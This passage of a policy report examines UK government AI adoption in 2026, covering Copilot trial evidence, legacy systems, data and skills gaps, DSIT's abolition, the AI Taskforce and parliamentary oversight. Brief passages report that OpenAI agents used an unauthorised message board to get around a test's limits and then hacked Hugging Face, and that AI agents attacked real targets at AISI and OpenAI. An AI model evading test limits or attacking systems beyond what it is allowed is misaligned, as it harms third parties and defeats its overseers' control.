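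The office may still benefit if people use the saved time well, but none of the three evaluations measured whether they did. In the Work and Pensions trial, 89% of users who answered the question said they spent it on other work tasks, and about 60% said they used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan. Some staff at Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

The Department for Business and Trade found no "robust evidence" that the time saved had made it more productive, although it had not set out to study this in depth. It also interviewed six colleagues without licences, and none had noticed an improvement. Six interviews are weak evidence, but colleagues might be expected to notice a large gain in a team's output.

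Checking AI output also takes time. In the same trial, 22% of the people who kept diaries said Copilot had given them false or misleading information presented as fact. Someone who has to read the original report to check a summary may save no time. Even a real saving can be lost later, for example if an official drafts a decision in half the time but it then waits a week for a manager to approve it.

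The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) warns the committees that oversee risk in public bodies not to assume that productivity gains will become savings for the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. A department can't work out how much time AI saved on a task unless it knows how long the task took before. The Public Accounts Committee has said that the civil service needs to understand better how its staff spend their time, according to WiredGov.

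Savings on the scale ministers have talked about would almost certainly mean fewer jobs. The public sector employs 6.2 million people at a cost of £260 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. If all of the £45 billion came from staff costs, they would fall by about a sixth. A 2024 paper from the Tony Blair Institute, which Dunton cites, forecast savings of tens of billions of pounds a year but suggested that one in five public sector jobs could go. Ministers can use each hour AI saves either to cut the wage bill or to improve services with the same staff.

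### Old systems

Gould and Saanumi concluded that departments could pilot AI well but that spreading it was slow and took a lot of resources. In the terms of Clifford's "Scan, Pilot, Scale" method, departments were mostly stuck at the pilot stage. Project teams struggled to show early results, buy what they needed and get their data ready. Several departments were also doing the same work without sharing it.

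Old computer systems, which officials call legacy technology, are the most basic obstacle. DSIT's 2025 review estimated that they made up 28% of central government's systems in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. In police forces and NHS trusts, the proportion ranged from 10% to 70%. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee found that about a third of the government's 72 highest-risk old systems still had no money set aside to fix them, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025).

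Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, shows how old systems limit a new tool. People can apply online, but DSIT found that caseworkers had to retype the information into several older systems. An AI assistant could help a pensioner fill in the form in minutes, but the caseworker would still have to retype the answers.

Even the percentages are uncertain, because officials disagree on what counts as old, or "legacy", technology. Jason Liggins, who runs a data centre company that the Cabinet Office partly owns, told MPs that the government treats everything outside the public cloud (shared computing rented from a company such as Amazon) as legacy, including new equipment. One MP replied that this was "not the right definition", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

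In May 2026 DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee that it could not rank old systems across government by priority. Its 2024 data was incomplete and out of date, and the severity scores did not closely match how much inefficiency a system caused, according to the *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) from Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises parliamentary papers. So the government cannot yet say which replacements would help AI most.

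### Data

Only 27% of officials who answered DSIT's survey thought their data gave them a full view of their organisation's operations. About 70% said their data was poorly coordinated and did not provide one reliable version of the facts. If two databases hold different addresses for the same person, an AI tool that reads both may send a letter to the wrong address.

AI can also expose carelessly stored files. Copilot can search any file its user has permission to open, and GDS warned that this may reveal files the user should never have been able to see. Most organisations in the GDS trial relied only on internal data and kept Copilot off the internet, but that does not stop it from finding a personnel file in a shared folder.

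According to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), the science committee found that the government's information security was not good enough to win public trust. The committee wanted ministers to name departments that neglect basic precautions, such as labelling sensitive documents.

### Skills and pay

Half of the public sector's campaigns to recruit digital and data staff failed in 2024, compared with 22% in 2019, according to DSIT's 2025 review. Technical architects, who design how computer systems fit together, earned about £30,000 a year less than their private-sector counterparts. Limits on permanent staff numbers were meant to save money but probably wasted it, because they pushed departments towards contractors, who cost about three times as much.

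Laura Gilbert, the first head of i.AI, told the science committee that digital expertise in government was "far below industry and far below where it ought to be". She said the people in charge of technical projects were often civil servants who had previously been director general of something else.

The government wants digital, data and cyber security specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5%. DSIT's last permanent secretary described the plan in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee on 14 July, a week before Burnham abolished the department (Mian, 2026). The plan included pay reform, apprenticeships, courses to retrain existing staff as data scientists and a scheme for software developers returning to work after a long break. A fuller workforce strategy was to follow later in the financial year.

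Mian also admitted that "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". Without them, the 10% target is hard to judge, because AI is changing which specialists a department needs. The government could reach 10% by hiring thousands of people and still lack the few specialists who can tell whether an AI system is safe to use on benefit claims.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

All three big trials tested a Microsoft product. Using one is convenient because departments already use Microsoft's software, and a Business and Trade official said Copilot's advantage was that it is "embedded in your applications". But that also makes it hard to switch to a rival assistant, since a department might have to change how its staff write, meet and store files.

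The science committee said the public sector depends on Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government had told the committee that officials often do not fully understand how one purchase will limit their later choices. He also could not give MPs an exact figure for government spending on technology, because the data on contracts and spending is so poor.

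Buyers also weaken their bargaining position by acting separately. DSIT counted 209 NHS bodies and more than 320 councils that each negotiated their own technology deals. The government has made it easier for smaller companies to compete, and by May 2026 its main purchasing system for AI listed 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. Listed suppliers may bid for work, but the figures don't show how many have won any.

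In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee complained that several of its earlier recommendations on technology suppliers were not fully in place, although the government had marked them as closed. It asked how departments would get the expertise to deal with suppliers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

### Who publishes what they use?

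The government has a public website where departments are supposed to record the algorithms that help them make decisions. The Public Accounts Committee found that it held "only a relative handful" of records by January 2025. A minister later told Parliament that no single compulsory system counts every AI tool in use, and that work on the Action Plan was making reporting more consistent, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*.

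This is a practical problem as well as one of principle. If a benefits office turns down a claim after an algorithm has flagged it as suspicious, the claimant needs to know the algorithm exists to challenge it. Without the same records, officials in other departments may pay for a tool that somebody else has already built or abandoned.

### The Public Accounts Committee and DSIT

The Public Accounts Committee published its report on AI in government on 26 March 2025. According to Whittaker's *How is AI used in UK government?*, the committee put old technology and poor data first among the risks to adoption. It gave DSIT six months to explain how it would pay to replace the riskiest old systems, and how it would measure the cost of replacing them and of leaving them in place. The committee also had "serious concerns over whether DSIT has sufficient leverage" over the rest of the public sector,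 according to FutureScot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*. It wanted a senior digital officer on the board of every department and agency.

DSIT promised to deliver all the recommendations but missed most of its deadlines. In a letter of 18 May 2026, it moved the deadline for measuring the cost of old systems, and for tracking the money to fix them, from January to autumn 2026. The deadline for better ways of buying AI slipped from January to September, and the deadline for stronger digital leadership in departments slipped from June to December. DSIT mostly blamed a lack of resources, reorganisation and the need to coordinate with other parts of government, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

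DSIT reported one recommendation, on the skills gap, as complete. It had told the committee on 11 May that 36 organisations had adopted its pay framework for digital staff, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The committee's chair wrote back in June to ask about progress, and Mian replied by letter on 14 July. DSIT seems to have used "complete" to mean that it had described its plan, because the skills gap remained. All the postponed deadlines fell after DSIT's abolition.

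### The Treasury's panel

The Treasury began its own work on spreading AI in February 2026. It set up a panel of outside experts that included IBM, the British AI company Faculty and the Tony Blair Institute. James Murray chaired the first meeting on 25 February as chief secretary to the Treasury. Gilbert, who had moved to the institute, reportedly attended.

The panel's job was to advise on how departments could use existing tools more widely, and to check whether they were sharing lessons from their pilots. It would also examine particular AI programmes and recommend changes to the government's overall approach. Its advice would inform the Treasury's search for efficiencies before the next spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years.

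The Treasury is well placed to do this work because it can give a department money to spread a tool or refuse to fund a weak one. Murray said he wanted "hard truths" from the panel, but IBM and Faculty sell technology services to public bodies, so they have an interest in the government buying more AI. The link to the spending review could also discourage departments from reporting large savings, because they may fear that the Treasury will take the money away. They may prefer to describe the benefits as better work.

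### What the centre can fix

Gould and Saanumi thought central teams were most useful when they solved a shared problem once, instead of helping each project separately. For example, a central team could check an AI note-taker for accuracy, security and legal problems, run a randomised trial that measured completed work, and publish the results for every department. That would be cheaper than 20 small trials that each rely on users' guesses.

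The centre can also negotiate contracts for many buyers together, set pay scales that specialists will accept, and require departments to publish which algorithms they use. Some of these powers belong to GDS or the Treasury, so the Taskforce would have to persuade them to act.

Funding rules are another shared problem. AI tools usually come as subscriptions, which departments pay for from their budgets for running costs. The science committee found that only 43% to 46% of digital spending came from these budgets, with the rest from budgets for long-term assets. It wanted running-cost budgets to cover 75% of digital spending by the end of the spending review period. A department cannot change this balance by itself, but the Treasury can.

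Other obstacles are inside the departments. Mian wrote that it was up to them to set their own digital goals and investments. They also employ their own staff, so the Taskforce cannot decide which posts to leave empty or how an official should use a spare half hour.

The Taskforce could help the Department for Work and Pensions get money to replace the old systems behind Pension Credit. But the department's own staff would have to work out which records are correct, move them without interrupting anyone's payments, and redesign caseworkers' jobs once retyping was no longer needed.

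## What had the Taskforce done by December 2026, and who checks it?

By early December 2026 the Taskforce had a chair, a minister, a director general and a security adviser, but it does not appear to have published a programme, a target or a result of its own. Other parts of government made most of the AI announcements in those months, and most were about security. Burnham made the most important one on 30 November, when he called for humans to keep control of AI, but the government's statement that day gave the Taskforce no role.

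Several committees of MPs can question the people involved, but Vallance does not have to answer to any of these committees. The business committee has been the most active, although its main job is to examine a department that the Taskforce is not part of.

### July to early December

| Month | Announcement | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| July | Burnham creates the Taskforce, with Vallance as chair and Narayan as minister | Both in post |
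| August | Ollie Ilott becomes director general | In post |
| September | Jade Leung becomes security adviser; Narayan announces £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents | No published result from the money |
| October | The Budget provides more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms | No published result yet |
| November | Burnham announces a Cabinet committee on AI and a review of departments' cyber defences | Too early for any |

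Only the appointments clearly belong to the Taskforce. Narayan's £115 million came from the Defence Investment Plan, and the Budget money went to bodies such as AISI and the Sovereign AI Fund. The Taskforce may have argued privately for some of this spending, since directing a strategy partly means securing funding, but ministers have not said so.

Four and a half months is also a short time, less than half the time officials allowed for moving the digital teams to DSIT in 2024. It would be unreasonable to expect shorter hospital waiting lists by December. But setting a target for waiting lists takes much less time than shortening them, and the government does not appear to have done that either.

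### What Burnham announced on 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other select committees, questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. On 30 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham how he would protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham told MPs that he wanted the day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". He read from the letter AISI had sent him the day before, in which its directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors were highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involved, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.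 Burnham thought recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months".

He proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- Developers build AI for good purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

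The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries. In the evening No. 10 also released a two-page letter from Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

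These principles do not bind any company yet. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered to have AISI test their models, but did not announce a law to make them accept. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him "that intervention is needed". That is encouraging, but a company that wants rules in general may still object to one that would delay its next model.

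Burnham was also responding to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI, although investigators had not finished their work. He asked the department to commission an expert-led review with lessons for the rest of government, and asked Romeo to arrange a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government was due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

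The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres. Organisations covered by the rules would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers had not decided whether the rules should cover government services. They promised only an amendment committing them to review the question, so the bill might not cover an attack like the one on the benefits department.

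### A Cabinet committee with a similar job

The most important announcement for the Taskforce is a new AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham will chair. The Prime Minister's Office said the committee's purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", which is close to what the Taskforce already does.

The committee will be able to bind every minister, because a Cabinet committee's decisions have the same force as those of the full Cabinet. The Taskforce can only try to persuade ministers. If Burnham's committee decided that hospitals should adopt a particular note-taking tool, the health secretary would have to support the decision in public or resign.

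The Taskforce could support the committee by preparing its papers, suggesting which disputes it should settle and checking afterwards whether departments had done what they agreed. The government did not say whether the Taskforce would do any of this, or which ministers would sit on the committee. Narayan would be an obvious member. Vallance is no longer a minister, so he would probably attend only when Burnham invited him.

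If the government does not connect the Taskforce to the committee, the committee could make the Taskforce less important. Vallance's main advantage is that he can take a dispute straight to the Prime Minister. A secretary of state on a committee that Burnham chairs can do the same, and also has a department and a budget.

### From adoption to security

In July the Cabinet Office described the Taskforce's purpose almost entirely in terms of public services and growth. On 30 November Burnham briefly mentioned healthcare, jobs and growth, but nearly every new commitment was about safety or cyber security. Most of Narayan's published remarks from August to October were also about safety, regulation or jobs.

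Security also got more than half of the new AI money, whichever of two government figures is used. The Prime Minister's Office said the Budget had put £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The Treasury had earlier given a figure of more than £400 million for the Budget's security spending, so the two offices probably counted different programmes.

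Parliament's attention also shifted towards AI safety. On 8 July Narayan and two other ministers gave evidence at the last hearing of the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry into how AI would affect companies and workers, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The committee opened its next AI inquiry in October and started with safety.

Ministers had good reasons for the change. AI agents had attacked real targets in incidents at both AISI and OpenAI, and the White House had briefly interrupted AISI's access to new models. Burnham told MPs, Byrne records, that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham gave no numbers, and some of the rise could be because victims have become better at recognising when an attack involves AI, but an increase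 this large would still be hard for any Prime Minister to ignore.

The government is still pursuing AI adoption. Burnham said in the same answer that AI would bring "huge societal gains" within a decade, and the programmes in DBIST and GDS continue. Better security also makes adoption safer. If a benefits office gives an AI assistant access to all its files, an attacker who takes over the assistant may be able to read them.

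But the Taskforce's leaders have limited time. Ilott and Leung both came from AISI, so they know the security problems well and may naturally concentrate on them. Public services could then get less attention without anyone deciding that they should. If the Taskforce had published targets for hospitals or job centres, MPs could at least notice this happening.

### Which committee covers what?

Most Commons select committees each examine one department. When DSIT was responsible for most AI policy, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was the obvious one to question it. At least six committees now have a claim to examine part of AI policy.

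| Committee | What it mainly examines | Whom it could question about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | DBIST | Reynolds, Narayan |
| Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs | The Cabinet Office and the civil service | Haigh, Narayan, Romeo, Ilott |
| Culture | DCMS | Nandy, the heads of GDS and i.AI |
| Science, Innovation and Technology | DSIT until July; its formal remit since then is unclear | Ministers and officials in all three departments |
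| Public Accounts | Public spending | The officials who answer for each department's money |
| Liaison | The Prime Minister's work | Burnham |

The public administration committee is the natural one to examine the Taskforce, because the Taskforce is in the OPMC. But the committee also covers the constitution and the whole civil service, and it does not specialise in technology. The science committee knows the subject much better, having spent years on AI and digital government, but the department it was examining no longer exists.

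The House of Commons appoints the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to examine the "expenditure, administration, and policy" of DBIST and its public bodies. This remit covers data centres and the Sovereign AI Unit but not the Taskforce or AISI. But committees can invite anyone they like, and Byrne's committee has questioned officials from the Cabinet Office and AISI.

These boundaries matter more when a committee wants to follow up on a promise. Suppose the Taskforce told a hearing that it would publish a target for hospitals and then did not. Byrne could write to complain, but Narayan could reply that the Taskforce was a Cabinet Office matter, and the public administration committee might not have heard the original promise.

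Parliament also looks at AI from outside this departmental structure. In July Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026) reported that peers used an urgent question about DSIT's abolition to press the new government to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, examined what happens to people whom AI harms. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that many regulators deal with some part of the problem but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". The committee also criticised technology companies' freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This is awkward for the Taskforce, because managers at a hospital or council have a sensible reason to delay taking its advice to adopt an AI tool if their organisation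 may have to pay for harm that the tool's maker was better placed to prevent.

### Does Vallance have to answer to Parliament?

Vallance does not have to answer to Parliament for the Taskforce, because he has not been a minister since 22 July, as Government Technology reported. Ministers must explain their decisions to Parliament and answer questions that members of either House put to the government. Vallance still sits in the House of Lords and can speak in its debates, but if another member asks the government about the Taskforce, a minister will reply.

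Select committees can ask Vallance to give evidence. Commons committees can formally order most people to attend, but not members of the House of Lords such as Vallance, so MPs have less formal power over him than they would over a chair from outside Parliament. He would probably accept an invitation anyway, since refusing would look bad for both him and Burnham.

Ilott would be easier to reach, but as a civil servant he would give evidence on behalf of his ministers. He could explain what the Taskforce was doing but would not normally say whether he agreed with it.

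This leaves Narayan as the main person who answers for the Taskforce in Parliament, with Haigh above him. He can explain its policies and progress, but he is less able to account for advice Vallance gives directly to Burnham, because he may not have seen it. Burnham could answer for that advice himself, but the Liaison Committee has only a few hours with him each year and has to cover every subject. The government could close much of this gap by agreeing that Vallance will appear before one committee at least once a year.

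### Onwurah's letter and Matt Clifford's two jobs

On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about two matters, one of which was AI safety. In July several OpenAI agents had used an unauthorised message board to get around the limits of a test, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to safety, whether companies had to report such incidents, and how confident the government was in the tests developers ran before releasing a model.

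The other was Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan. According to The Stack, he had announced two days earlier that he was joining Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on risky research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", because much of that research involves AI. She asked how the government had assessed the conflict and what would stop ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

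On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He wrote that he did not want his new job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", as Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported.

The reply about Clifford came from Chris McDonald, the science minister in DBIST, because ARIA belongs to that department. McDonald (2026) told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, ten days after the government abolished DSIT, which had overseen ARIA. In August officials agreed that Clifford could do both jobs if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company.

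McDonald let Clifford stay as chair until 6 November to give ARIA time to prepare for a successor, but set further conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and had to report to DBIST every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

Parliamentary pressure worked quickly here, since Clifford resigned two days after Onwurah's letter. But officials had privately accepted the arrangement weeks before MPs heard of it. In the Business and Trade Committee's letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked Reynolds to publish the advice behind that decision and to say whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior public jobs and large technology companies. He also complained that DBIST had not told his committee about the resignation, even though the committee's job is to examine DBIST.

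The Taskforce may face similar conflicts of interest. If it recruits people from AI companies, as the Vaccine Taskforce recruited from industry, some will have shares in those companies or hope to return to them. The government does not appear to have published rules on such conflicts for the Taskforce, and the Clifford case is a good reason to do so before the first difficult appointment.

McDonald wrote that Narayan would answer the questions about safety separately. It is unclear whether he did. On 7 September Narayan gave Parliament a written statement about the incidents at AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered some of the same issues. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said of new laws that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He enclosed his article for The Times as an account of the government's approach.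 So Onwurah's question about whether voluntary promises were still enough had no clear public answer by that date.

### The business committee's inquiry

Byrne's committee tried to get an answer at its hearing on 13 October. Its possible questions included whether the law should require safety tests before a model's release, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). MPs first heard from a panel that included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

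Government officials appeared last. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed witnesses from AISI, the Cabinet Office and DBIST, but not Vallance, Narayan or Ilott. MPs therefore mostly examined the government's AI safety policy and did not get to question the people who run the Taskforce.

Afterwards Byrne said that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This is his summary, and he was arguing for new rules, but it fits what Narayan had written three weeks earlier.

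The hearing was the first in a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, which the committee announced the next day. It plans to keep the inquiry open, return to unanswered questions and track the government's promises. This could suit the Taskforce's work well, because changing how a hospital uses AI takes years and a single hearing would cover only the beginning.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's first report, in November, was about safety and went further than Burnham did twelve days later. The committee wanted a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, clearer ways for injured people to get compensation, and better protection for whistleblowers. It also listed the lack of a power to restrict or stop a model's use among the gaps in Britain's rules. Byrne told Burnham that the prime minister's four principles echoed many of the report's, and they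 do overlap on transparency and independent checks. But developers could end up in court for breaking the legal duty, while they would face no penalty for ignoring Burnham's principles.

The committee also argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, so ministers who want faster adoption have their own reason to take up the committee's proposals. The government normally has two months to respond to a select committee report, so its reply would be due in mid-January 2027.

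## Does the new arrangement strengthen AI policy or scatter it?

The new arrangement has strengthened some parts of AI policy and scattered others. Burnham gave AI security and overall AI strategy a stronger position by bringing them into his own office. But he separated teams that had worked together on getting AI into public services, and by the autumn it was still hard to tell who led on some subjects.

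Burnham made two decisions on 21 July, either of which he could have made without the other, and supporters and critics often address different ones. He strengthened the centre of government, which the Institute for Government had wanted for years, and he abolished DSIT, which drew far more criticism.

### The government's case

In the statement announcing the changes, Baroness Smith said the scale of AI's advance required "a strategic, whole-of-government approach from the centre", Computer Weekly reported. The rest of DSIT's work would go where it could have "the most direct impact". Less than a day later, Cabinet Office minister Baroness Anderson defended the decision in the House of Lords. She said the government should not treat science and technology as "an isolated issue" and that the new structure would be "more coherent, agile and effective", according to City AM.

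In practice, this is an argument about authority. A technology secretary who wants hospitals to use AI has to persuade the health secretary, who has the same rank and may have more urgent things to do, whereas the Prime Minister can insist. In 2025 the Public Accounts Committee doubted whether DSIT had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector, so ministers were responding to a real problem.

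But they said that no single department should own technology because it affects everything, and that the centre of government should own AI for the same reason. These positions can be reconciled if the centre decides what the government wants from AI and departments do the work. The centre would then need a way to make departments follow its decisions, and the Taskforce has neither an announced budget nor the power to give orders.

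Anderson's main evidence that AI would now matter more was Narayan's promotion. Computer Weekly reported that Anderson said AI would have "a dedicated minister" attending Cabinet because technology was moving faster than at any time in perhaps the last hundred years.

Anderson was less convincing when Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether the government would now concentrate on the areas where Britain has an advantage or keep trying to lead in all of them. Dixon said the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion on AI in 2026 and that Britain was spending roughly 0.3% of that, which would be £1.5 billion. Anderson replied that technology would drive economic growth, and that AI and science would be central to all eight of the government's priority industries. Her answer suggests ministers had not chosen. The need to make such choices is one of the better reasons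 to have an AI unit at the centre of government, because a department responsible for one industry is unlikely to ask for less money.

### A stronger centre without abolishing DSIT

Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government made the fullest case for the new centre from outside government. In *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister*, he called the changes "vital, long overdue and welcome". He thought No. 10's muddled structure made the Prime Minister's instructions unclear and encouraged infighting, and that its staff had developed an "inward-looking bunker mentality". Like his colleague Hannah Keenan, he worried that keeping the Cabinet Office would reduce the reform to a branding exercise.

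Thomas did not discuss the abolition of DSIT, and his argument supports only part of what Burnham did with AI. He wants the centre to follow the rule "Only do what can only be done at the centre", and he would apply it strictly. For example, he wants to move the compensation scheme for victims of infected blood out of the centre, even though he considers it important.

Some of the Taskforce's work passes this test easily. If the health department and the Treasury disagree about who should pay for an AI tool, only somebody above both can settle it. Testing AI models passes less easily, because AISI did it from DSIT for more than two years. Adoption passes only in part. Only the Prime Minister can put real pressure on a reluctant secretary of state, but a team in any department can build a note-taking tool or write guidance for hospitals. Thomas's rule therefore supports a small AI unit in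 the OPMC more clearly than it supports moving AISI there.

Burnham could have left the detailed work to DSIT and created his Taskforce, and later his Cabinet committee on AI, without closing a department. Sunak's AI taskforce of 2023 reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, and Starmer had an AI adviser in No. 10 while DSIT ran most of the programmes.

Plunkett (2026), in *Don't scrap DSIT*, proposed a compromise while the abolition was still a rumour. He suggested moving the parts of DSIT that deal with industry to a ministry for industry, which is roughly what Burnham did, but keeping AI and GDS together in a smaller department whose main job would be to help councils and local services.

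He argued that this would serve Burnham's aim of moving power out of London. Councils are tied to old computer systems run by outside contractors, and he wrote that leaving each council to build or buy its own replacement would be "about as empowering as handing out straitjackets". Central government could instead provide shared tools for tasks like payments and data exchange, and local teams could build on them. DSIT had already begun to work this way through its GDS Local team and the AI incubator's projects with council planning officers.

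Plunkett's plan seems better suited to public services than the one Burnham chose, because it kept the people who build AI tools next to the people who set the rules for using them. It would have done less to strengthen AI strategy across government, since the smaller department would still have had to persuade larger ones to cooperate.

### Critics of DSIT

Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, said DSIT had not been an unqualified success, according to Ball. His complaints included "low morale, perpetual restructuring, leadership questions", slow progress on important policies and too much deference to American technology companies and AI hype. Computer Weekly also noted that DSIT had gone through a long series of interim leaders and several digital ministers in three years, and had sometimes struggled to get other departments to support its work.

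Even Dunlop, who thinks abolishing DSIT was a mistake, accepts that the department had little influence at first and that the arrival of the digital teams in 2024 made it harder to fill senior posts. She argues that Burnham should have given DSIT the backing it lacked, and that by July 2026 it had got through the worst of the disruption from its creation and was starting to establish itself.

The problems Freeguard lists gave ministers good reason to be dissatisfied with DSIT, but another reorganisation is an odd way to address constant restructuring, and it is unlikely to raise morale soon. Moving AI strategy to the Prime Minister's office also does not make ministers more sceptical of what AI companies tell them. The move is most likely to help with the reluctance of other departments.

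Tom Skinner, a former special adviser at DSIT, thought much more highly of the department. Before the decision was final, he wrote that scrapping it "would be an act of national self-harm". He credited it with the Action Plan, the Sovereign AI Unit and the recruitment of leading technical experts, and argued that it had achieved these because its secretary of state and officials could concentrate on a few clear goals. Skinner was defending his own former department, but Burnham's government has kept most of the programmes he named, so ministers presumably agree that DSIT got some important things right.

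The technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt was more relaxed. She told Ball that she expected grand plans for digital public services to fade while the culture department worked on online safety and Jonathan Reynolds looked for foreign investment. She thought this might not be a bad thing after six years of "absolute breathlessness" about technology. She was right about public services, where ministers have announced little since July, but wrong about AI as a whole, which became one of Burnham's most prominent subjects after security incidents forced him to focus on it.

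Some people also saw advantages in reuniting science with business. An unnamed former ministerial adviser took the decision as a sign that Burnham wanted a "fresh start" on science funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). Greg Clark, a former business secretary, wrote that government "has too many silos" and that a combined department could be more effective.

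Science was in the business department from 2009 to 2023. In *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster*, Hillman (2026), who was a special adviser to the universities and science minister for part of that time, remembers this as a "pretty happy" arrangement. A large department also gives its secretary of state more weight in Cabinet.

Ben Johnson, another former DSIT adviser, expected the opposite. He told City AM that science, AI and innovation would have to compete with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy for Reynolds's attention, and were "just not going to get a look-in". Vivienne Stern, who runs the lobby group Universities UK, feared that the business department would come under pressure to spend more of the research budget on immediate priorities. Anderson told the Lords that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion for research and development, but DBIST could still move money within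 that total from long-term AI research to projects expected to produce results sooner.

### Three departments instead of one

Dunlop's main objection is that AI is a broad and poorly defined subject, and DSIT could look at all of it together. Its secretary of state was responsible for AI companies, data centres, new technologies such as quantum computing, and the government's own digital strategy. Three departments with many other responsibilities now share that work. She expects them to find it harder to coordinate, and to lose some of the expertise and focus DSIT had built up.

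Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, made a similar complaint and warned that the new departments could be overloaded and "may lack capacity" to give technology the attention it needs (Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*).

DSIT's staff moved with their work, so the new departments gained people as well as duties. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) shows that three of the culture department's five directors general in charge of policy and services now run digital work, so digital government is clearly a major part of what the department does. But extra staff don't give a secretary of state more time. Lisa Nandy, for example, also has to get the proposed social media ban for teenagers through Parliament.

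Ball thought it was unclear how much AI policy Narayan would oversee day to day as minister, and warned that Burnham might have spread it "so thinly that no one is able to grasp it". Ball based this partly on Tom Loosemore's early summary of the new structure.

This criticism was reasonable in July but looks too strong now that Narayan has a full list of duties, which covers most of AI policy. He also replied himself, on Cabinet Office headed paper, when the business committee asked about AI regulation in September.

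The main exception is the AI policy in DCMS, where he has no post. The DCMS chart shows the Government Chief AI Officer, the chief technology and data officers, a centre of expertise in buying technology, and a separate team for "Creative Industries and AI". If the Taskforce wanted every hospital to use the same contract for AI tools, it would probably need help from Nandy's staff.

Copyright is the clearest example of a subject with no obvious lead department. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee that examines DCMS, wrote to a DCMS minister to ask which minister and department now led on AI and copyright. According to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), DCMS had said only that it would work with other departments. Dinenage also asked when officials would start a planned summer consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face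 or voice.

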